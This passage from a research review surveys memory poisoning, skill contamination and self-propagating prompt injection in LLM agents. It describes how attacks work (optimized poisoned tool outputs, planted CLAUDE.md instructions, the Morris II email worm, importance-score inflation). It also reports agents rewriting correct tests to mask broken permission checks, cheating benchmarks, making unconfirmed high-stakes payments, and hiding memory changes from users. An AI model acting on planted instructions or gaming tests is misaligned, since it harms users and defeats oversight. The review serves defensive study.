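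*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of dependence directly, using four published attacks and four memory systems. Rewording the hostile text to resemble future requests made it easier to retrieve, but reduced the share that the agents stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. Storage also reduced retrieval, from 93.1% of the attacks when the researchers put the original text straight into memory to 77.9% after the memory software had rewritten it.

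An attacker who can test the text on a similar system can tune it for all the stages together. Zang and colleagues' method does this. It influenced the agent's later behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier attack, and still succeeded 41% to 66% of the time against eight defences.

### MemoryDojo: one poisoned tool output, many sessions

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to track how long a poisoned memory entry lasts and whether it spreads, which a test with one session for planting and one for checking cannot show. It has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks, with a separate session for each task. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

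The researchers append hostile text to only one tool output, usually in the first session, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. The text is meant to create a lasting habit, such as transferring $10 to a stranger's account or recommending a particular hotel.

Each time the agent retrieves poisoned content, MemoryDojo records its source. Retrieving an entry written in the poisoned session counts as persistence, and retrieving one that the memory system created or rewrote later counts as propagation. The benchmark then measures what the agent does. Behavioural reach (BR) is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective in at least one session after the poisoned one. Task-level reach (BRT) is the share of all later sessions in which it does so. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the objective in session $t$ of run $j$ and 0 otherwise. If run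 $j$ has $T_j$ sessions, the poison arrives in session $t_j$, and there are $n$ runs, then

$$\text{BR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t}\ge 1\Big], \qquad \text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j\sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j-t_j)}$$

One unauthorised payment in 20 later sessions makes the whole run count towards BR, but adds only one session in 20 to BRT.

### Five memory systems compared

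The first results are for tasks in a single domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. "Retrieved" is the share of all later sessions in which the agent received poisoned content, including runs where nothing had been stored. Multiplying it by "acted on if retrieved" therefore gives BRT without using the write rate again:

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved | Acted on if retrieved | Later tasks reached (BRT) | Runs reached (BR) |
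|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four systems stored the poison almost every time, yet the share of runs reached ranged from 16.7% to 45.7% among them. Yang and colleagues trace much of the variation to what each system keeps and returns:

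- A-MEM stores a note for each session, with much of the original text, and returns whole notes.
- Memora stores short facts linked to the sessions they came from. A harmless fact can therefore bring a poisoned session into the context along with it.
- Graphiti keeps the full session but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run it had stored the attacker's text word for word, but none of the facts it returned contained it.
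- Letta puts a small "core memory" into every context, and searches the rest.
- Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session, which can remove the hostile instruction before it is stored.

Letta's two measures of reach are close, which suggests that the attack seldom succeeded but affected most later tasks when it did. That would fit a memory system in which the agent always sees part of the memory.

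The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the hostile text for each memory system, using a description of the system and feedback from simulated tasks. Behavioural reach rose to 71.0% for A-MEM, 66.7% for Memora, 50.5% for Letta, 39.8% for Mem0 and 30.1% for Graphiti. Letta retrieved the new text only slightly more often, but GPT-5.6 Luna acted on 64.1% of what Letta retrieved, up from 23.6%, so the first table would have been a poor guide to Letta's safety against a careful attacker.

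The rewritten attacks also spread more. The share of poisoned retrievals in A-MEM that included at least one entry from outside the original write rose from 40% to 63% after the rewriting. If a user had found and deleted the original entry, most of those sessions could still have retrieved a copy. Several entries that agree may also look like an established rule, which is one reason the researchers suggest for the higher success rate.

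### What fifty earlier sessions change

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. For the last 31 trajectories, each memory system first processed between 38 and 62 harmless conversations, about 500 messages in all. The fair comparison is with the same mixed-domain tasks without that history:

| Memory system | Retrieved, no history | Retrieved, with history | Runs reached, no history | Runs reached, with history |
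|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

The write rates hardly changed. Letta still stored the poison in 96% of runs, but the agent did not carry out the attacker's objective in any later session. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material, so the poison was usually not stored permanently. In the other systems, harmless entries competed with the poisoned one for retrieval, as Dong and colleagues had found with MINJA.

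Memora's 45.2% is high, although the agent carried out the objective in only 5.3% of later tasks. If the objective is a bank transfer, carrying it out once may be enough. Memora and A-MEM also answered the most questions about the earlier conversations correctly (75.0% and 76.9%). This is weak evidence of a trade-off because it covers only five systems, but it is consistent with the comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes.

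The mixed-domain runs also give some evidence of how long poisoned memories survive, which studies of the 2024 and 2025 attacks had barely measured. Without the earlier conversations, reach declined in four systems as more sessions passed after the poisoned one, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions.

### Claude Code and Codex: hard to write, easy to obey

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain text files. Claude Code automatically loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built a workspace for an invented software engineer and first tried to use hostile outside content to make the agents overwrite their memory files. This proved difficult, but the attempts were preliminary and the paper gives no success rate.

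For the main experiment the researchers put the hostile instructions into the files themselves and gave the agent an ordinary task. One instruction told it to add code that prints the user's private login key. The second called for an outdated package with known security holes, and the third for recommending an Amex credit card in all financial advice. Each figure comes from ten trials:

| Model | Print private key | Install unsafe package | Recommend card |
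|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because each instruction was in a different file. GPT-5.2's zero is also misleading, because the model accepted the package instruction as legitimate but did not run it. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package.

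Models that refused an instruction did not always remove it. In longer sequences with a harmless session between two tests, Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card rule as an injection and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it instead of doing so itself. The rule was still there at the end of nine out of ten sequences. If the user later switches to a weaker model, that model will read the same file. GPT-5.2, by contrast, replaced the private key instruction with a security rule in all ten sequences.

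Haiku 4.5 printed the key in six of ten first tests and all ten second tests. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the code it wrote the first time made the same code look normal the second time. With so few tests, chance could explain the increase, but a contaminated instruction could gain support from the agent's own work in this way.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents whose memory is already contaminated. In its 104 memory tasks, a planted rule links an innocent phrase in the user's request to a harmful action. The share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 38.5%. The average over 12 models was 42%, compared with 9% for injections in web pages, emails and other outside content. The tasks differed, but the gap is consistent with models giving more weight to their own memory than to outside content.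 Opus 4.6 also graded the results, so its large lead should be treated with some caution.

Warning the user may not help much either. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted advice in a memory file telling coding agents to leave out security checks, then tested the agents on 36 tasks. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which the developer may never read. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack sometimes went on to produce vulnerable code.

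### Why the studies disagree

In a study by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false conversational memories, while Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make Codex, running on the same model, change its memory files. These results are compatible because the studies differed in method and target. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find a text that worked, and their assistants had a tool designed for saving facts about the user. Gadgil and colleagues made a few attempts to alter files that contain the agent's working instructions, which they suspect agents treat as more privileged than other text.

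Coding agents are still vulnerable to attackers who can get text into their memory files without going through the model. Researchers at Cisco compromised Claude Code's memory in a way that lasted across projects, sessions and reboots. Gadgil and colleagues report that the researchers used a malicious software package to change the files, so they did not need to persuade the model to save anything. Anthropic changed Claude Code after working with Cisco on the problem. A developer can also let an attacker in by copying a ready-made CLAUDE.md from the internet or accepting a proposed code change that edits one. The write rate is irrelevant to such attacks, and the high rates at which models obey planted instructions are a better guide to the risk.

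The write rule matters when the attacker controls only a document or an email. In some of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a separate model, the memory manager, decided what to save and saw only the user's request and the assistant's answer. The hostile document could then reach memory only through that answer, and the write rate for conversational memories fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over six assistants, the rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It varied more by assistant, from 11% for Sonnet 4.6 to 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro when averaged over the five managers. The paper's conclusion that the manager matters more than the assistant holds only if Sonnet 4.6 is left out.

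Agents built on fairly recent models can also have overly broad permission to write. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run in which OpenClaw, using GPT-5.4, read an email disguised as a note from its owner. It saved the attacker's text to the user's profile and left the email out of its summary, so the user saw no sign of the change. A single run can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent with file access can fail at the stage where Codex and Claude Code did not.

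The model's effect is hard to separate from that of the software around it. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the document format and memory instructions of a Claude or Gemini assistant, while Sonnet 4.6 remained fairly resistant to agent-action memories even in more permissive set-ups. In MemoryDojo, the attacks were optimised for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Letta ran on Luna, it retrieved the poison in 72.2% of later sessions and carried out the attacker's objective in 46.3%. When it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, it retrieved the poison in every later session but carried out the objective in only 15.1%.

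## 2026: contamination without an attacker

In all the experiments on poisoned memory, someone planted the hostile content. Ordinary work can contaminate an agent too. A tool may return an outdated value, or the agent may save permission given for one small job as a general rule. The agent may also turn a procedure that worked once into a skill and apply it to jobs it doesn't suit. Most of the defences described so far look for signs of an attack, which are absent in these cases.

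### Faulty tools

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, introduce ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. They started from tools that worked and added five kinds of fault:

- Specification drift: the tool no longer matches its description, for example because a field has a new name or a number is in a different unit.
- Invocation error: the agent makes the right call, but the software in between drops or alters part of it.
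- Execution failure: the tool times out or crashes.
- Output drift: the right value arrives in an unexpected format.
- Cross-source conflict: several tools return incomplete or contradictory information.

Every task could still be solved, for example by retrying, switching tools or comparing sources, but the best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the five models tested scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked. On average, models scored highest on tasks with output drift (58%) and lowest on tasks with invocation errors (26%).

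The agents seldom gave up. After the first failed call, they retried the same tool 44% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. When Tian and colleagues explained the tool fault to an agent after it had failed, it recovered 60% to 80% of the lost accuracy. Ten extra rounds without that hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so the main difficulty was recognising the fault.

Accuracy also fell as tasks required more tools:

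| Model | Up to 3 tools | 4 tools | 5 or more tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.0% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% |

The average success rate over all 12 models was 42%, 39% and 34%. If each tool independently had probability $q$ of causing no error, a task with $n$ tools would succeed with probability $q^n$. A success rate of 42% with three tools gives $q \approx 0.75$ and predicts about 24% with five, so errors accumulated more slowly than this model implies. Part of the decline may also be unrelated to the faults, since longer tasks can be harder even when every tool works.

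Within a task, a wrong value from one tool can become the input to the next tool. ToolBench-X stops when the task ends, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would save the value and reuse it later.

### How a small permission becomes a rule

An agent can go wrong by relying on an accurate memory as well as on a wrong value from a tool. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trap*, using harmless sessions in which nobody asked for or rewarded bad behaviour.

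In the first experiment, the agent did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it, in one of six wordings, that there was no need to ask. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had been talking only about deleting some test results.

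The researchers then opened a new session, loaded the note automatically and set a task with much higher stakes. A model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. In one task, the user asked the agent to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 queried the account in all ten runs without the note but applied the settings in all ten runs with it.

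In 200 of the 300 scenarios, the agent should have asked the user first, and in the other 100 it should have run an optional check that would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. When the models had their own notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of scenario. The effect was about as strong in everyday matters such as housing and education as in coding, where the notes came from. The notes also led agents to skip checks that wouldn't have interrupted the user.

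For comparison, some agents received the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. These are the average rates of unsafe action in the 200 scenarios where the agent should have asked:

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
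| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

### Overgeneralising when writing and when reading

An agent can go wrong when it writes the note or when it uses it. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations to which the user's words in the original session $H$ really apply. Let $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ be the situations that the stored memory $m$ covers as worded, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ acts on it. The agent has overgeneralised in writing if the memory covers more than the session justified:

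$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent is following a memory that is too broad. If $x$ is also outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent has overgeneralised when reading the memory.

For example, an agent's note might read "don't ask before deleting scratch files" or just "don't ask." An agent that follows its notes literally is safe with the first version but skips every confirmation with the second.

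A transcript adds nothing to what the user said, so $\mathrm{sc}(m)=\mathrm{sc}(H)$ and any harm it causes comes from reading. Sonnet 4.6's 33.4% with transcripts shows that reading alone can be a large problem. The higher rate with notes suggests that writing adds to it, but the difference between the two rates isn't a clean measure of the harm from writing, because notes and transcripts also differ in length and form, and an agent can interpret a note even more broadly than it was written.

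The difference between notes and transcripts also depends on the type of task. In 47 scenarios, the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time in these scenarios, whether it had a note or a transcript. In the other 153 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't yet know why.

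A model also compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them, using a five-level scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. But narrow wording offered little protection. Notes in the lower three levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% at the top level. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes led it to act unsafely more often.

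### Kindness, strictness and outdated tests

The second experiment concerned feedback. In some sessions, a user described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. The resulting notes made agents more lenient about unrelated work in later sessions. When the weaker of two poems was attributed to the user, Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 21% of the time without the notes and 55% of the time with them. In other sessions, users complained that lenient feedback had let their mistakes through. Notes from those sessions made agents more critical, and the share of sound arguments in which Opus 4.7 found flaws rose from about 1% to 60%.

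The third experiment used software tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. Each agent first made ten repairs in which the code was right and the test was out of date, so the correct fix was to update the test. It kept notes as it worked. The researchers then gave it a correct test that caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 3.2% of runs without memory, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 82.3% of runs with its notes and 0.8% with transcripts.

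In 79% of the disabled tests, counting all five Claude models, the agent had rewritten the expected result to match the faulty result. If a developer later repairs the safeguard, the test will fail and the repair will look like a mistake.

The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating it. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model in each family was affected more. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the five, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. However, these rates count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, so the notes affected it more than the main figure suggests.

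The experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real use. The researchers scripted the sessions, simulated the high-stakes actions and chose tasks that the memory did not apply to. They also loaded each memory directly into the context, whereas a deployed agent would have to retrieve it from many others. Five of the six models come from Anthropic, which also employs one of the paper's authors.

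The software-test results come from only six series of notes per model. Opus 4.8 disabled 8.0% of the tests after five repair sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. A steady effect of experience wouldn't produce that pattern, so the wording of individual notes probably matters a lot.

### Voyager stores what worked

An agent that writes its own skills also has to decide which experiences to keep. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an early example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager sets itself a task, writes a program to carry it out, runs the program and revises it using the game's feedback. A separate instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic, and if it judges that the task is complete, Voyager stores the program as a skill. For later tasks it retrieves the five most relevant skills and can use them to build more complex ones.

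Without its critic, Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents in physical and simulated worlds.

Later evidence supports learning from successes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, had a model write skills from different mixtures of successful and failed runs. In all six combinations of two agents and three benchmarks, skills based only on successes improved performance compared with having no skills, while skills based only on failures reduced it. For Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the success rate was 59.4% without skills, 75.5% with skills from successes and 51.6% with skills from failures.

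Voyager's test still has two gaps. The critic is a language model and can be wrong, a problem that was studied in 2026 using mathematical models of self-graded memory. Voyager also doesn't check whether a skill that completes its own task interferes with others.

### When more skills make an agent worse

Shang, Xu and colleagues studied the second gap on Terminal-Bench 2 in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026). Their agent attempted 50 tasks in each of five rounds. After each round, the software distilled the runs into short written skills and added them to the agent's instructions for the next round. One version kept every skill, and another kept only those that passed a series of admission tests. Without learned skills, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

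| Round | Skills kept, no tests | Success | Skills kept, with tests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the tests, performance peaked in the third round and then lost most of its gains. Shang and colleagues explain this with three levels of harm. Let $S(M)$ be the agent's success rate with the set of skills $M$. Adding a further set $A$ changes it by

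$$g(A) = S(M\cup A) - S(M)$$

A skill $s$ causes individual contamination if $g(\{s\})<0$, meaning it lowers performance by itself. Two skills $a$ and $b$ cause combinatorial contamination if each is harmless alone but $g(\{a,b\})<0$, for example because they give conflicting advice. Systemic contamination is the overall result, in which performance rises and then falls as the number of skills grows.

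### Why deleting the bad skills recovered so little

One remedy is to find the harmful skills and delete them. When Shang and colleagues removed eight of the 179 skills in the final collection, performance recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost since the third round. That is a recovery of 14%, though they report 17% based on the rounded figures of 2 points out of 12.

The researchers say this happened because the agent's existing skills were in the context when the software wrote new ones, so a mistake in one could pass into the next. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version control system Git led to two more, for merging and rebasing. Both remained after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks. This fits the earlier definition of propagation, except that no attacker started it.

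When the researchers also deleted every skill descended from the eight, they recovered 6.7 points. Doing this in practice requires a record of which skills were in the context when each new skill was written, and existing skill libraries don't keep such a record.

Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong. If the operator has saved a copy of the library from the third round, restoring it should bring back the 62%, though the agent would lose everything learned since. Inheritance doesn't explain the whole loss, because 5.6 points were still missing after the descendants were gone. The rest might come from conflicts among the remaining skills or from the size of the collection. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of relevant skills among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet task success stayed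 stable. But their agents could choose which skills to open, while Shang and colleagues put all of them into the agent's instructions.

### Testing skills before the agent can use them

In the version with admission tests, each new skill starts outside the agent's context and must pass two gates. The first gate tests the skill by itself. A program checks its format, a language model checks it for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice, and the agent attempts a separate set of 14 tasks with and without the skill. The skill fails if it lowers the success rate.

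The second gate tests skills together. Starting from an empty set, the software adds whichever skill improves joint performance the most and stops when no remaining skill helps. This doesn't guarantee the best combination, but it can catch conflicts that individual tests miss.

The gated version ended with a 72% success rate and about a fifth as many skills. Removing the trial on separate tasks lowered the success rate by 10 points, removing the joint selection by 8, removing the language model's review by 4, and removing the format check by 2. The tests of behaviour therefore contributed more than the inspections of text. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of failures caused by skills, explains that such comparisons matter because an agent that fails with a skill might have failed without it too.

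The evidence for these gains is limited. The 72% comes from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills. On 25 tasks reserved for the final test, the success rate rose from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks, and Shang and colleagues do not report how the version without admission tests performed on them. On 200 short tasks from another benchmark, the agent scored 57.5% without learned skills, 65.5% with all 179 and 69.0% with the 37 that passed the admission tests, so even the full collection helped with simpler work. The drop from 62% to 50% was a difference of six tasks out of 50, and the confidence intervals in the main experiment are about 30 percentage points wide and overlap in the middle rounds.

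The method also needs tasks with a reliable automatic check. Such tasks are common in command-line work but rare for an assistant that handles someone's email.

### Better at the task, less likely to refuse

A skill can improve an agent's performance and still make it less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this kind of decline in safety "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, and found it in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow. One coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

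The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

Agents also caused unsafe outcomes by reusing tools they had written themselves. Shao and colleagues had eight models create a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

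*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on all seven models tested became less safe when given harmful requests after learning only from harmless tasks. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before learning and 51% afterwards. Longer prompts can make models behave differently, so the researchers also replaced the stored experience with neutral instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out only 38%, so the content of the experience was responsible for the increase. When agents could also save examples of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but refused more harmless requests.

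In November 2026, Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same trade-off in skills (*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*). Across five models and three benchmarks, harmless skills raised success on legitimate tasks by 10.3 points and unsafe actions on harmful requests by the same amount. Skills written by experts also raised unsafe actions. When the researchers refined the skills for 100 steps using feedback from legitimate tasks only, success on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9. For one model, they also compared skills with the records they were distilled from. The skills led to more unsafe actions on all three benchmarks, much as the Claude models' notes usually did more harm than transcripts.

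Greater competence, rather than a loss of safety, explains part of this, because an agent that is better at using tools will also be better at misusing them. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which an agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't format its commands properly, and stored experience fixed that. But competence doesn't explain why the coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points. In these studies the user still has to ask for something harmful. Liang and colleagues' scenarios are more worrying in this respect, because the user's later requests were legitimate too.

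*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that, in most categories, assistants with harmless personal details in memory complied with harmful requests more often than assistants without memory. The increase was smallest with Mem0 and large with A-MEM, which keeps more detail. Mem0 was also the safer of the two in MemoryDojo, so storing less detail may help against both problems.

### What can a content filter catch?

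A filter can catch a harmful procedure that appears in a skill's text. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, mixed malicious tasks into an agent's experience, and the agent turned some of the harmful steps into skills. In their defence, one model looks for unsafe passages in each new skill and another deletes or narrows them. The defence also tracks harm when the agent later uses the skill. With the defence, harm in new sessions on harmless tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

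A note that correctly records a user's preference contains no malicious passage, and neither does a skill that explains how to upload a file. Liang and colleagues conclude that filters for malicious content "have nothing to catch". Checking where the content came from wouldn't help much either, since the user really did state the preference.

A different kind of check could compare each note with the session behind it and flag notes that overgeneralise. However, the high rate of unsafe actions with narrow notes suggests that this check would miss much of the harm. Shao and colleagues instead tried to change how their coding agent used its memories, by telling it to treat them as references rather than rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

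Checking the agent's actions worked better. Zhang and colleagues had a guard review each tool call before it ran, along with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. With skills installed, the guard cut unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points on the three benchmarks. It also lowered success on legitimate tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, although the agent still did better with skills than without them. On household tasks, 44% of runs with harmful requests still included an unsafe action.

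That guard's task was easier because the request itself was harmful. In Liang and colleagues' payment example, the request was legitimate, so the guard would have had to detect the unverified account in the settings. In the 100 scenarios where only an optional check reveals the problem with a reasonable-looking action, a guard would have to require that check.

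## 2024 to 2026: spread from one channel to another and between agents

Contamination can spread among the entries of one memory store, and a faulty skill can lead an agent to write other faulty skills. It can also spread between channels, because an agent that keeps both notes and skills may turn one into the other, and between agents, because many agents read what others write. Research on spread between channels and agents began in 2024 with hostile text that passed from one assistant to another.

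### Morris II: an email that assistants copy

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm that targets email assistants and named it Morris II, after the 1988 internet worm. Greshake and colleagues had already made an assistant forward a hostile email to everyone in an address book. Morris II works even if the assistant has no tool for sending email, because it spreads through the assistant's memory and the user's own messages.

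The assistants in this attack store all incoming email in a searchable database. When a user asks for a draft, the assistant retrieves related emails and adds them to the context. The attacker's email contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into whatever the model writes, and a harmful task, such as listing private details from the other retrieved emails. If the assistant retrieves that email, the draft may contain the private details and a fresh copy of the instructions. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores that copy. The attack exposes the private details to the user's correspondents but doesn't send them to the attacker.

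The researchers tested the worm in a laboratory on 20 mailboxes from the energy company Enron, each containing 100 emails. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20 emails in the context, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time when the assistant was writing a reply or expanding the user's text. They concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails.

That estimate depends on the mailboxes being small, since the 20 emails retrieved were about a fifth of everything stored. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, the 20 would be drawn from a hundred times as many emails, so the worm would be less likely to be among them. The hostile email also began with a description of Enron, which made it resemble the company's other mail. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved this version 77.1% of the time, but a version that began with a general greeting only 19.5%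 of the time.

Assistants copied the worm more reliably than they retrieved it. In chains of 20 assistants where the researchers guaranteed retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the worm and carried out its task more than 90% of the time at the eleventh assistant. At the twentieth, the rate was close to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that each assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days.

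### Prompt Infection: from one agent to its colleagues

Some applications divide a job among several agents, for example with one reading documents, another querying a database and a third writing code. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an attacker can reach the other agents through the first, even if only the first sees outside content. A hostile document makes the first agent pass on the attacker's instructions along with a shared note. The database agent then adds private records to the note, and the coding agent writes a program that sends them to the attacker, so no single agent needs access to both the records and the network.

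When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an attack that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Copying mattered less when all agents shared the full message history. For data theft with more than three agents, the non-copying attack did slightly better, probably because each agent had less to reproduce correctly.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising and ignoring the attack, but it was also better at carrying it out. GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the instructions or did nothing, so fewer attacks succeeded against it overall.

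Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in the town of 10 and after about 11 in the town of 50. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching all 50 would take at least six turns even with perfect transmission.

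This rapid spread depended on memory. The agents retrieved three memories at a time, partly according to an importance score that GPT-4o assigned. The hostile text included an instruction to rate it as highly as possible, which raised its score from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without that instruction, other memories displaced the text and the infection died out after three turns.

### Zombie Agents: from a web page to later actions

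In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the contamination stays within one agent but moves from a tool output into memory and then into later tool calls. The attacker controls only a web page, which the agent reads during a harmless task.

The researchers tested two kinds of memory with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The first kept only the most recent text, so an ordinary injection disappeared once enough new text arrived. The improved attack told the agent to revisit the attacker's page before acting, which added a new copy to memory each time. The hostile text stayed in the context throughout the 20 later tasks. This method works only while the page is online, so blocking one address could end the cycle.

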